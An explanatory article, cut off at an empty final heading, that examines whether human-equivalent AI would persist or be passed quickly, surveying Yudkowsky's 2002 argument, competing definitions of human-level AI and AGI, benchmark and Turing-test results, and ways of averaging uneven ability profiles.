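# Is human-equivalent AI a stable category, or a level that AI passes through quickly?

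## The claim that human-equivalent AI would not last

Human-equivalent AI is AI that matches a human, either in each ability or overall, with strengths making up for weaknesses. Writers on AI have asked since the 1950s what would follow if people built it. AI might reach the human level and stay near it for decades, or it might quickly pass it.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that human-equivalent AI would not last. He was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he announced a draft of the paper on 21 April 2002. Most of the paper is a theory of what a general intelligence consists of, and the claim comes near the end, in section 3.3. Yudkowsky writes that AI below the human level and AI above it are both plausible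 as "self-consistent durable entities", but "Human-equivalent AI is not." He calls human equivalence a chimera, meaning both a mythical creature and an awkward hybrid.

Yudkowsky's summary a few lines later is more guarded. He finds "no current grounds" for picturing an AI with a human balance of competencies, and none for expecting AI to spend an extended period in the human range of general intelligence. In both statements, the burden of proof falls on whoever expects AI to settle at the human level, and neither specifies a period in months or years. He also openly assumes that people can build a general intelligence.

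### What the terms meant

The 2002 paper does not define human equivalence. Its scale of overall intelligence runs from tool-level AI through "prehuman" to "infrahuman" AI and stops there, a gap that Yudkowsky himself points out. The missing definitions are in the glossary of an earlier work, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a long design study for benevolent AI.

| Term | Meaning in the 2001 glossary |
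|---|---|
| Infrahuman AI | Below human ability; usually a fairly mature AI that is capable of general thought but is not yet close to human intelligence |
| Near-human AI | Close to human intelligence: a little above it, a little below it, or above it in some abilities and below it in others |
| Human-equivalent AI | Past a threshold of general competence "in some sense"; in a single domain, able to grasp human concepts and do work as good as a person's |
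| Transhuman AI | Substantially beyond human intelligence: weakly, by a margin like Einstein's over the average person, or strongly, by a margin like a human's over a chimpanzee |

Yudkowsky calls his definition of human-equivalence "ambiguous and arguable", and remarks that transhumanity is more blatant. An AI that far exceeds humans is easier to recognise than one that matches them.

In the entry for near-human AI, Yudkowsky writes that under a "hard takeoff", near-human AIs "would exist very briefly, if at all". A hard takeoff is a jump, within days or hours, from prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence to strong transhumanity or the still higher level he calls superintelligence, so the brevity follows almost by definition. The 2002 paper later makes the claim without assuming a hard takeoff, and gives reasons that would also apply to slower progress.

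The near-human entry also covers both an AI that is about level with people at everything and one that is far ahead in some abilities and far behind in others. The 2002 description of infrahuman AI allows the same unevenness, since such an AI may excel in a few domains where it has advantages that humans lack. "Infrahuman" therefore means AI with some general ability that is clearly below a human's overall, and "transhuman" means AI that is clearly above human ability overall. "Superhuman" describes ability at a single task. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, was superhuman at chess but far from transhuman.

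### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky does not number his reasons, but they sort into four premises:

1. Machines and brains differ in design and hardware, so a machine's abilities will not stand in human proportions.
2. Nothing makes the human level a natural stopping point.
3. The human range, meaning the span of performance in a field from a stated low human level (a beginner's, say) to that of the best human, is narrow compared with the pace of AI progress.
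4. Self-improvement, meaning AI doing work that makes AI itself more capable, may raise that pace.

In support of premise 1, Yudkowsky lists advantages a machine could have. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a 2002 chip could execute billions of sequential steps in that time. A machine could therefore run simple, routine chains of thought orders of magnitude faster than a person, even if it gained much less on thinking that needs many processes at once. Computers are also good at exact calculation and long iteration, and lack the built-in pattern completion of brains. An AI could absorb new hardware, or share memories and skills directly with other AIs. Its designers could also give it a sense for program code comparable to human vision. Yudkowsky likens a human programmer to a blind painter, and thinks an AI with such a sense might beat people at programming before it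 matched them in general intelligence. Each of these advantages would improve some abilities more than others. The human mix of abilities evolved under hunter-gatherer conditions, which the builders of a machine don't need to reproduce.

Premise 2 rests on an argument from coincidence. Yudkowsky argues that people see human-level intelligence around them because humans were the first hominids to cross the minimum threshold for rapid cultural growth and, eventually, for scientists who study minds. This explains why observers find themselves at this level without assuming that it is a limit. Even if human evolution had stalled against some barrier, that barrier would apply to natural selection working on neurons, and there would be no reason to expect programmers working on transistors to meet it at the same level. AI can develop in several ways, and all of them would have to fail at exactly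 the human level for AI to reach that level and stay there. Yudkowsky concedes that some basic bound might rule out any intelligence above the present human level, but he knows of no evidence for one.

The paper is least explicit about premise 3. Early on, Yudkowsky distinguishes the "surface variation" that makes one person slightly smarter than another from the vast store of complexity that separates a human from an amoeba, and says that AI research is concerned with the latter. Much later, he argues that although AI progress seemed slow in 2002, AI was improving enormously faster than human intelligence, and computing power per dollar was doubling every eighteen months. By his figures, prefrontal brain capacity relative to other primates increased sixfold in the five million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans, while computer hardware, at the doubling rate of 2002, improves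 sixfold in 3.9 years. He grants that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware. Together, these remarks suggest a narrow band that a fast-moving technology soon crosses, but he does not include the band's narrowness in his closing list of reasons.

Premise 4 depends on a distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Human culture improves itself weakly, because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge but human brains stay much the same. Strong self-improvement also raises the intelligence of whatever is producing the gains. Yudkowsky's example is a "seed AI", which its builders design to understand and improve its own code. Whether it can keep improving depends on what he calls the ladder question, which is whether reaching one level reveals enough new improvements to reach the next. If it does, a small change can set off a long chain of others.

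He expects human programmers to do nearly all the useful work in the early stages, and says he has no idea at what point open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast it would go. However, self-improvement could begin before AI reaches the human level. Optimising compilers, which turn source code into efficient machine instructions, had already taken over work that programmers once did by hand.

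A simple ratio shows how premises 2 to 4 fit together. Take some scale of overall ability, let W be the distance on it from a low human level to the best human, and let v be the rate at which the most capable AI climbs. If v is steady, the time that AI spends between the two levels is

T = W / v

If the human band is 10 points wide (W) and AI improves by 20 points a year (v), AI crosses the band in six months (T). Under premise 3, W is small relative to v, so T is short. T could still be long if progress stopped within the band, but premise 2 rules this out. Self-improvement (premise 4) raises v and so shortens T further, but T can be short without it if the band is narrow enough. The lack of a natural stopping point does not by itself make T short, because AI that never stops improving may still improve slowly.

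### Balance and duration

Premise 1 is not part of that ratio because it supports a different conclusion. A system's ability profile is the list of its levels across many abilities. Premise 1 supports the *balance claim*, that a machine is unlikely to have a human ability profile unless someone builds it to have one. Premises 2 to 4 support the *duration claim*, that AI will spend little time at a roughly human overall level. Yudkowsky's sentence about durable entities does not separate the two claims, though his closing summary does.

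Either can be true while the other is false. Suppose there are only two abilities, calculation and conversation, that a typical human scores 10 in each, and that the overall level is the plain average of the two scores.

| | Calculation | Conversation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Machine A, at first | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Machine A, thirty years later | 18 | 2 | 10 |
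| Machine B, at first | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Machine B, one year later | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Suppose machine A is the best AI that anyone can build for thirty years. The balance claim then holds, because the machine's profile is nothing like a human's, but the duration claim fails, because the overall level stays human for all that time. Machine B's profile is exactly human, which counts against the balance claim if its builders were not aiming for that. But it supports the duration claim, because within a year the machine is far above the human level.

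The example also shows why "human-equivalent" always needs a qualifier. If the word means matching people in each ability, machine A never qualifies. Somebody who accepts only the balance claim could then agree that human-equivalent AI will not last, but only because it will never exist. If the word means matching people overall, machine A qualifies for thirty years and the 2002 claim is false of it. A record of very uneven machines could also support the balance claim and weaken the duration claim, because an AI that overtakes people at calculation while it lags badly at conversation may need many more years before its last ability catches up.

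The claim that human-equivalent AI would not last is also limited to the most capable AI of its day. If somebody kept an old program running at a human level for fifty years, that would not refute the claim.

### Earlier versions of the claim

The expectation that machines would soon move past the human level dates back to at least 1951, when Alan Turing said that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments by Muehlhauser, 2012). Later writers tied this expectation to differing notions of human equivalence.

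The mathematician Irving John Good (1962) compared levels of machine intelligence by their cost. He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence, meaning the capacity before any education, of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but a further "small percentage increase" in cost would reach the level of the baby Newton and better. This is premise 3, that nearly all of the distance lies below the human level and very little of it separates an ordinary human from an extraordinary one.

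In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) suggested that doubling the spending on a machine of ordinary intellectual attainments would probably make it ultraintelligent. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Premise 4 derives from this argument. But Good's explosion starts from a machine already well above the human level, so his argument relies on the cost estimate for the step from ordinary to ultraintelligent.

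Hans Moravec, a roboticist who wrote *Mind Children* (1988), measured human equivalence by computing power. Yudkowsky cites his 1988 work first among those who speculated that transhuman AI would shortly follow human-equivalent AI. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, reports that most participants at an August 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power, while another thought they might be ten orders of magnitude short. This measure covers only hardware, so a computer could meet it and still lack the programs to do anything a person can do.

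Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, writes that if people can create an "awake" machine with the intelligence of a person, there is little doubt that they can construct more intelligent beings "shortly thereafter". Very fast hardware would be enough to take a human-equivalent mind past the human level, but would make it only "weakly superhuman". On inadequate hardware, the same mind would be slow. "Strong superhumanity" would need a better kind of mind, because a dog's mind running at high speed, he suggests, might never arrive at a human insight. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and speculated about what the world might look like a month or two afterwards, or a day or two.

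Vinge expected human-equivalent machines to survive long after the leading AI had passed them. He thought they would still have niches in a world of superhuman intelligences, in autonomous devices or as components of larger minds. Some would be more like whales than people. Others would be very human-like, except for a one-sided dedication that would have put a person of 1993 in a mental hospital.

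## What "human-equivalent" could mean

Yudkowsky's glossary gives one definition, but writers on AI have meant at least six different things by "human-equivalent" or its near-synonym "human-level". The definitions differ in what a machine must do, which human it is compared with, and how much money and time it may use.

| A machine qualifies if it... | Human yardstick | Cost and speed |
|---|---|---|
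| is at least as good as a human in every ability | A typical adult, or an expert in each ability | Any, unless the definition adds a limit |
| is as good as a human on average | Usually a typical adult | Any, unless speed is one of the abilities |
| is worth hiring in place of a person | The worker whom it would replace | No dearer than the worker for the same output |
| is par-human in contests, winning some and losing some | The opponent, from a club player to a world champion | The rules set the time; any cost |
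| can do human jobs | A competent worker in each job, so in effect a workforce | Fast enough for the job; any cost |
| passes for a human in conversation | The person in the other chat, usually an ordinary adult | About as fast as a person types; any cost |

Many researchers now use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) where older writers used "human-level AI". "AGI" distinguishes AI that can do a wide range of tasks from AI that can do only a few, but most definitions set the threshold at some human level.

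Whether AI counts as human-equivalent can depend entirely on which humans it is compared with. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), notes that AI can already do things that most people can't, such as winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. He doesn't find it very interesting that AI can beat a randomly chosen person, because employers mostly hire specialists. An AI could be much better at contract law than the median adult but much worse than the median lawyer.

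### Every ability or the average

If a machine has to match people in every ability, its weakest ability decides whether it qualifies. If it only has to match them on average, the answer depends on the kind of average. Suppose an AI scores 20, 2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on five abilities, and the median human scores 1 on each. The AI's arithmetic mean is 4.6, which is above the human level, but its geometric mean is about 0.94, which is slightly below it.

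| Rule | Calculation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (20 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 5 | 4.6 | Far above human |
| Geometric mean | Fifth root of 20 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 | About 0.94 | Just below human |
| Minimum | Lowest of the five scores | 0.1 | Far below human |
| Share of abilities at or above human | 2 out of 5 | 40% | Below human in most abilities |

The arithmetic mean is high only because of the 20; the other four scores average 0.75. One very high score affects the geometric mean less, but can still distort it. If the AI's best score rose from 20 to 200, the geometric mean would rise from just below human level to clearly above it, at about 1.48, even if the AI got no better at the things it does badly. The minimum and the share would not change.

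Both means also need a scale on which "twice as good" makes sense. A machine can calculate twice as fast as a person, but it is hard to say what conversing twice as well would mean. Finding the share of abilities at or above human level, or checking whether the minimum reaches 1, requires knowing only whether each score is below the median.

*Human-Level AI* (2014), by the research group AI Impacts, argues that the first machine to meet the every-ability rule, by being at least as good as a human at each skill, will in practice be much better than a human at many of them and may seem "very super-human". If all five abilities in the example improve at the same rate, then by the time the weakest has risen from 0.1 to 1, the others stand at 200, 20, 6 and 3, and the geometric mean is about 9.4. Even if the builders worked only on the three weak abilities, the machine would still score 20 and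 2 on the other two when the last of the three reached 1.

If "human-equivalent" means at least human in every ability, the claim that AI passes through this level quickly is close to true by definition for any machine with uneven abilities. When such a machine first qualifies, it is already above human level on any average, so from then on it spends no time at human level overall. The claim is about the pace of progress only if "human-equivalent" refers to an overall level.

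AI Impacts also considers a looser standard, "competitive with a human", for a machine that has some superhuman talents and lacks some human skills. The group finds this standard hard to define meaningfully. Companies already pay more for some machines than they would pay a person, and the group remarks that a microscope might be superhuman in that sense.

### Worth hiring, and able to do the job

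The microscope example shows that market value alone is too loose a test, but cost still matters. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can do what a human does, however expensive or slow it is, from AI that costs no more than a human and can replace one in the same situations. A machine that did one person's work for ten billion dollars a year would meet the first definition, but no employer would use it. The group thinks the first meaning is the relevant one for how people will react to such AI and whether it might cause destruction. The second is relevant to the labour market and to rapid economic growth.

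AI could also replace human workers without matching the quality of their work. AI Impacts imagines an AI that replaces every hairdresser because its haircuts are so cheap, although they are slightly worse in some ways. The 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts cites avoid this problem with a much stricter standard, which is met when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This standard combines the every-ability rule with a limit on cost, and excludes tasks such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage.

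Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in 2005 to replace the Turing test with an "employment test". He first required AI programs to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform. He then required only that they have the potential to automate those jobs, partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as buggy-whip making did. *What is AGI?*, an article from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, adopts the test as a provisional definition. It suggests running the test by listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence.

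MIRI's article says this would be "a bit 'unfair'", because probably no single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. A machine that passed them would match a workforce and be far more versatile than any one worker. Someone who compares it with one person would already call it transhuman.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Such a system has to beat people at most of this work, though not all of it, and operate largely without direction. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that observers might look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI. The launch materials made no such formal claim, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

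The published scores don't show whether Astra meets the charter's definition. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of multi-step workflows. Comparing Astra with a worker would also require the worker's scores on these benchmarks. GDPval, a test with tasks from 44 occupations, does compare models with professionals. VentureBeat reports that, according to OpenAI, the earlier model GPT-5.2 did at least as well as leading professionals on 70.9% of GDPval's well-specified tasks. However, a job also includes work that isn't well specified, so a system could pass most of these tasks and still be unable to do the whole job.

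### Par-human in contests

A contest avoids much of this difficulty because anyone can count wins and losses. Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment (the problem of making AI do what people intend), has a scale for ability within one domain, *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*. Most of its examples come from board games.

| Level | Meaning within the domain | Arbital's example |
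|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing that its human operators can't | Chess in 1966, against a human master |
| Infrahuman | Definitely weaker, but makes some surprising moves | Chess in 1986, against a human master |
| Par-human | Sometimes wins and sometimes loses | Chess in 1991 on a home computer, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally competent people | Chess just before 1996 |
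| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Gains nothing from human advice | Chess in about 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Better by orders of magnitude, or wins in ways that shock human experts | Go in 2017, which showed the first signs |
| Optimal | Plays perfectly | Checkers in 2007 |

"Infrahuman" here describes play at one game, whereas in Yudkowsky's 2002 paper it describes general ability. The chess dates also do not all refer to the same opponent. At the par-human level, Arbital's comparison changes from a master to a strong amateur and specifies a home computer, so the date for par-human play against a master would be later than 1991. Arbital's date for efficient play is tentative and comes with a request for a citation.

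The levels don't have to come in this order. People can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so optimal play at that game isn't superhuman. In a more complex game, a program might shock masters with its strength but still occasionally make moves they can see are wrong. It would then be strongly superhuman but not efficient.

Human-level ability in one field is weak evidence about overall ability. In the 1960s, I. J. Good expected a short step from ordinary to ultraintelligent machines, and in 1976 he wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of ultraintelligence. In an article that quotes him, MIRI points out that machines passed the best human chess players long before anyone had built AGI.

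A model can match or beat humans under one set of test conditions and fall well below them under another, so the conditions can matter as much as the opponent. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions, and human testers solve essentially all of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it could not. In the more generous set-up, it also beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, says that even a near-perfect score does not prove AGI, because the puzzles, unlike the real world, are closed and rule-bound.

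### Indistinguishable in conversation

Alan Turing (1950) proposed a contest called the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden participants and tries to tell which is which. Turing first described the game with a woman and a man pretending to be her, but researchers now usually pair a person with a machine. People often say a machine passes if interrogators identify it correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes, but *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on imitation games, notes that this figure comes from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

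In the two-player version, the interrogator talks to one participant and decides whether it is human. *Who are you?* reports that the best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of such games, while real people passed in 66%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports that, in a two-player trial, interrogators did no better than chance at judging whether GPT-4 was human. A machine can meet that standard and still pass much less often than real people do.

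The three-player version, in which the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time, is harder for the machine. Interrogators spotted earlier language models in it more than 90% of the time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this version with two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, were included for comparison. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of games when its prompt gave it a persona to play.

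Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human well over 50% of the time, whereas a perfect imitation would be chosen over a real person only half the time. They evidently noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and the people, and took it as a sign that the machine was the human. So the result shows that GPT-4.5 was convincing, but not strictly that it was indistinguishable from a person.

The five minutes also had to cover both conversations. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) describes a replication with 15-minute games, in which some models still passed the 50% mark but by a narrower margin. It also describes another attempt at the three-player game that had the opposite result. Language models' success at this test therefore depends on the prompt and perhaps on the time allowed.

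Even a secure pass on the Turing test would be weak evidence of a machine's overall level. An AI far better than people at arithmetic would have to hide this to pass, so passing doesn't rule out superhuman ability. It also doesn't show that the machine can do tasks that need more than a few minutes of text.

### Two ways to score a system

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) attempts to combine the choice of abilities and the choice of humans in a single framework. It rates a system separately for generality, meaning how many tasks it can do, and for performance. The lowest AI performance level, Emerging, is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. Competent, Expert and Virtuoso start at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who write English fluently.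 Superhuman means better than all humans. The paper classifies Deep Blue as a narrow Virtuoso system and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a narrow Superhuman one.

A general system reaches a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues hesitate to specify the proportion, but expect it to be very high and probably short of 100%. The AI with five abilities would not be Competent even if "most" meant a bare majority, because it reaches the human median in only two. Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks belong on the list, and whether the people in the comparison may use tools. Mathematical software makes a person far better at mathematics, so allowing tools could greatly raise the level an AI has to match.

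In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI. They judged these systems Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics. Todd reports that a 2025 update of the paper still put AI at the Emerging level. These ratings are judgements rather than test results, since the 2023 paper proposes no benchmark. The levels are also wide enough that AI can improve a great deal without reaching the next one. The framework still helps in assessing how long AI stays in the human range, because it defines that range as starting at the level of an unskilled human and ending when AI outperforms everyone at most cognitive tasks.

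*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper adapts tests that psychologists use on people. The tests cover ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a century of such testing. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum score of 100.

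| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The cap of 10 points stops one enormous strength from hiding the weaknesses. With a similar cap of 1 on each ability, the AI that scored 20, 2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would get 60% instead of an average of 4.6. But because of the cap, the total can show when AI reaches the human level but not when it passes that level or how far beyond it has gone. Hendrycks and colleagues also set a high bar for 100%, which represents somebody who has mastered everything in the tests, not just somebody with a college degree.

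In August 2026 the framework's website still listed GPT-5's 57% as its latest score, although OpenAI had released several newer models by then. Todd guesses that GPT-5.4, with software that lets it act as an agent, would do better, especially on memory, but doubts that it would reach 100% on every ability. The 57% therefore measures AI in 2025 and is probably too low for the best systems of late 2026.

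Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile of scores because the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, praises their definition for its precise human baseline but finds it unclear whether an AI that performs only when prompted would qualify.

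Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to letting strengths compensate for weaknesses at all freely. He uses a family of averages called generalised means, which for scores s₁ to sₙ take the form

M = ((s₁ᵖ + ... + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The number p controls how much a strength can offset a weakness. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is about 0.32 for the five-ability AI. As p falls further, the result approaches the minimum.

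On a slightly earlier version of the scores, Fourati gets 58% for GPT-5 with the arithmetic mean, 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make a true geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the 16% depends on which number he picks. His preferred measure averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1, and gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. Every version shows progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 except the strictest ones, which stay at zero until no zero scores remain.

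### Whether to drop the term

Arbital advises against the term "human-equivalent" because it implies a roughly human balance of abilities, such as being about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic. It calls such a balance unlikely. It also suggests avoiding "human-level", partly because somebody will object that AI won't have a humanlike balance of abilities, and the conversation will move away from its original subject.

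Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. They say people are good at the tasks that mattered for their survival and blind to how much lies outside that range. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because a program that plays far better is not particularly difficult to write. The group therefore considers definitions such as Hendrycks and colleagues' inconsistent, because those definitions call a human range of abilities "general".

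Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have too little time, memory and data to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems. This dispute is about the word "general", and a machine can match human abilities, or fail to, however narrow those abilities are.

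Their second complaint, which does bear on human-equivalence, is that there is no reason to expect the most capable AI to have the same mix of abilities as people, or to treat human performance as the natural reference point. They propose aiming instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. Their definition still needs a human baseline, because someone has to check whether the system exceeds humans, even though learning speed can be measured without one.

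Todd gives a reason to keep the human level as a rough marker. AI with a narrower range of abilities than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, but AI that could do almost everything a person can might act independently, more like an addition to the workforce, and could take over AI research. This supports watching for AI that at least matches people in nearly every ability. It is a weaker reason to watch for AI that matches people on average across abilities, because such AI could still lack a skill it needs to work alone.

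Todd prefers more precise terms whenever possible, such as those used by AI Futures, the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast. One of its milestones is AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another is superintelligence, which AI reaches when its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. If the median professional scored 10 on some scale and the best human scored 15, superintelligence would begin at 25. The wider the gap between the median professional and the best humans, the further AI has to surpass the best humans to count as superintelligent.

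## Comparing impressive with embarrassing behaviour

One informal way to judge an AI's overall level is to compare the things it does that would impress us in a person, such as proving a difficult theorem, with the things that would embarrass a person, such as miscounting a handful of objects. If the two roughly balance, the AI counts as human-equivalent overall. This method allows for very uneven abilities, but someone has to define "impressive" and "embarrassing" before counting examples of each.

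### A version that can be counted

Call a task hard if only 5% of people can do it, and easy if 95% can. An impressive success is a hard task that the AI does, and an embarrassing failure is an easy task that it doesn't. If the AI attempts 1,000 tasks of each kind, with S impressive successes and F embarrassing failures, two numbers describe the result:

ratio = S / F

total = S + F

The average person succeeds at 5% of the hard tasks and fails 5% of the easy ones. That gives 50 impressive successes and 50 embarrassing failures, a ratio of 1 and a total of 100. The figures in the other rows are invented.

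| | Impressive successes (S) | Embarrassing failures (F) | Ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 50 | 50 | 1 | 100 |
| Very able person | 200 | 10 | 20 | 210 |
| Uneven AI | 600 | 600 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Machine that can do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Machine that can do everything | 1,000 | 0 | Undefined | 1,000 |

The uneven AI has the same ratio as the average person, but surprises us twelve times as often. The ratio measures its overall level, and the total measures how much its profile differs from a person's. The total alone doesn't show unevenness, because a machine that can do nothing and one that can do everything both reach a total of 1,000 without being uneven. When the ratio is near 1, a high total can only come from great strengths combined with great weaknesses.

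An AI with a ratio of 1 does as many tasks in total as the average person. It does S + (1,000 − F) tasks, which comes to 1,000 whenever S equals F, and the average person also does 1,000 of the 2,000 tasks, 50 hard and 950 easy. The measure is therefore an arithmetic mean in another form, except that one enormous strength can't dominate it, because doing a task brilliantly counts no more than just doing it.

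The ratio ignores tasks between the two extremes. An AI could have a ratio of 1 and still do 90% of the tasks that half of people can do, so it would be well above average on those tasks. The ratio also becomes unstable when failures are rare. An AI with 900 successes and 3 failures has a ratio of 300, and avoiding one more failure raises the ratio to 450. The difference S − F rises only from 897 to 898, so it is a better guide to how far an AI has gone past the average person.

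### Who chooses the tasks

How an AI compares with a person depends heavily on the mix of tasks. *2017 Artificial Intelligence report card* illustrates this with a "Machine IQ". On its "Swedish furniture test", a person might be a thousand times better than a machine, which would limit Machine IQ to 0.1. On multiplication, Machine IQ would be a trillion. The report card makes a more rounded estimate by listing typical human activities over a year and assessing which of them an AI could do, how quickly and how well.

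Choosing only tasks with the right human success rates doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an AI succeeds at 90% of hard exam questions but only 10% of hard practical jobs, and has 500 embarrassing failures. If 800 of the 1,000 hard tasks are exam questions, it has 740 impressive successes, or about 1.5 for each embarrassing failure. If only 200 are exam questions, it has 260, or about 0.5 for each failure. The average person scores 50 on either list, so the human results give no way to tell which list is fairer. On both lists, the AI's impressive successes and embarrassing failures add up to far more than the human total of 100, at 1,240 and 760. Such a test could give good evidence that the AI's profile is unhuman but still leave its overall level in doubt.

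The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to the idea of an overall level of intelligence. They imagine listing every type of cognitive task, weighting each type and combining a system's results into a single score. They argue that any such model would be arbitrary, because another about as plausible would always give a very different result. They accept that if intelligence lay on a single scale, AI would have to pass through the human level to get above it, but they think intelligence has no well-defined human level or maximum.

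This is a serious problem for dating when AI reaches the human level, but less so for estimating how long it stays there. If AI is below people on every plausible list of tasks in one year and above them on every such list in a later year, it crossed the human level in between, even though the date differs from list to list. The objection would be fatal only if plausible lists kept giving conflicting results indefinitely.

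Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect broadly capable AI to keep an unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses, without ever going through a phase in which its range of abilities looks human. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls such systems "savant" AI and warns that people who don't expect superintelligence until AI acts just like them may be caught off guard. In terms of the two numbers, an AI's ratio could pass 1 without its total ever coming near 100.

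A list based on what people can do also leaves out what nobody can do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people can't detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Such feats couldn't be on the list of hard tasks, because 5% of people have to be able to do each task on it. The measure would therefore miss some ways in which AI might exceed people.

### Which errors matter

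A plain count gives every failure the same weight, though some do far more harm than others. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* describes a hypothetical machine that far surpasses people at everything except cooking fine food. It could still cure cancer or conquer the earth, so its one weakness would hardly matter. *Can AI models reason like a human?* suggests that before anyone claims human-level reasoning for an AI, it should do routine tasks reliably "100% of the time" and never make things up, since an employee who made things up would do most jobs badly. This bar is stricter than the human level, because the average person fails 50 of the 1,000 easy tasks.

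A compromise is to weight failures by the harm they do, using the same weights for people. Suppose 60 of the uneven AI's 600 failures are grave and count ten times as much as the others. Its weighted failures come to 1,140, and its ratio falls from 1 to 0.53. If one of the average person's 50 failures is grave, the person's weighted failures come to 59 and the human ratio falls to 0.85. The AI's ratio is then about 62% of the human one. But the right weights depend on the job. A made-up reference is a grave error in a legal brief but a trivial one in the first draft of a novel, so a weighted ratio measures fitness for a particular purpose more than general ability.

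### When feats become familiar

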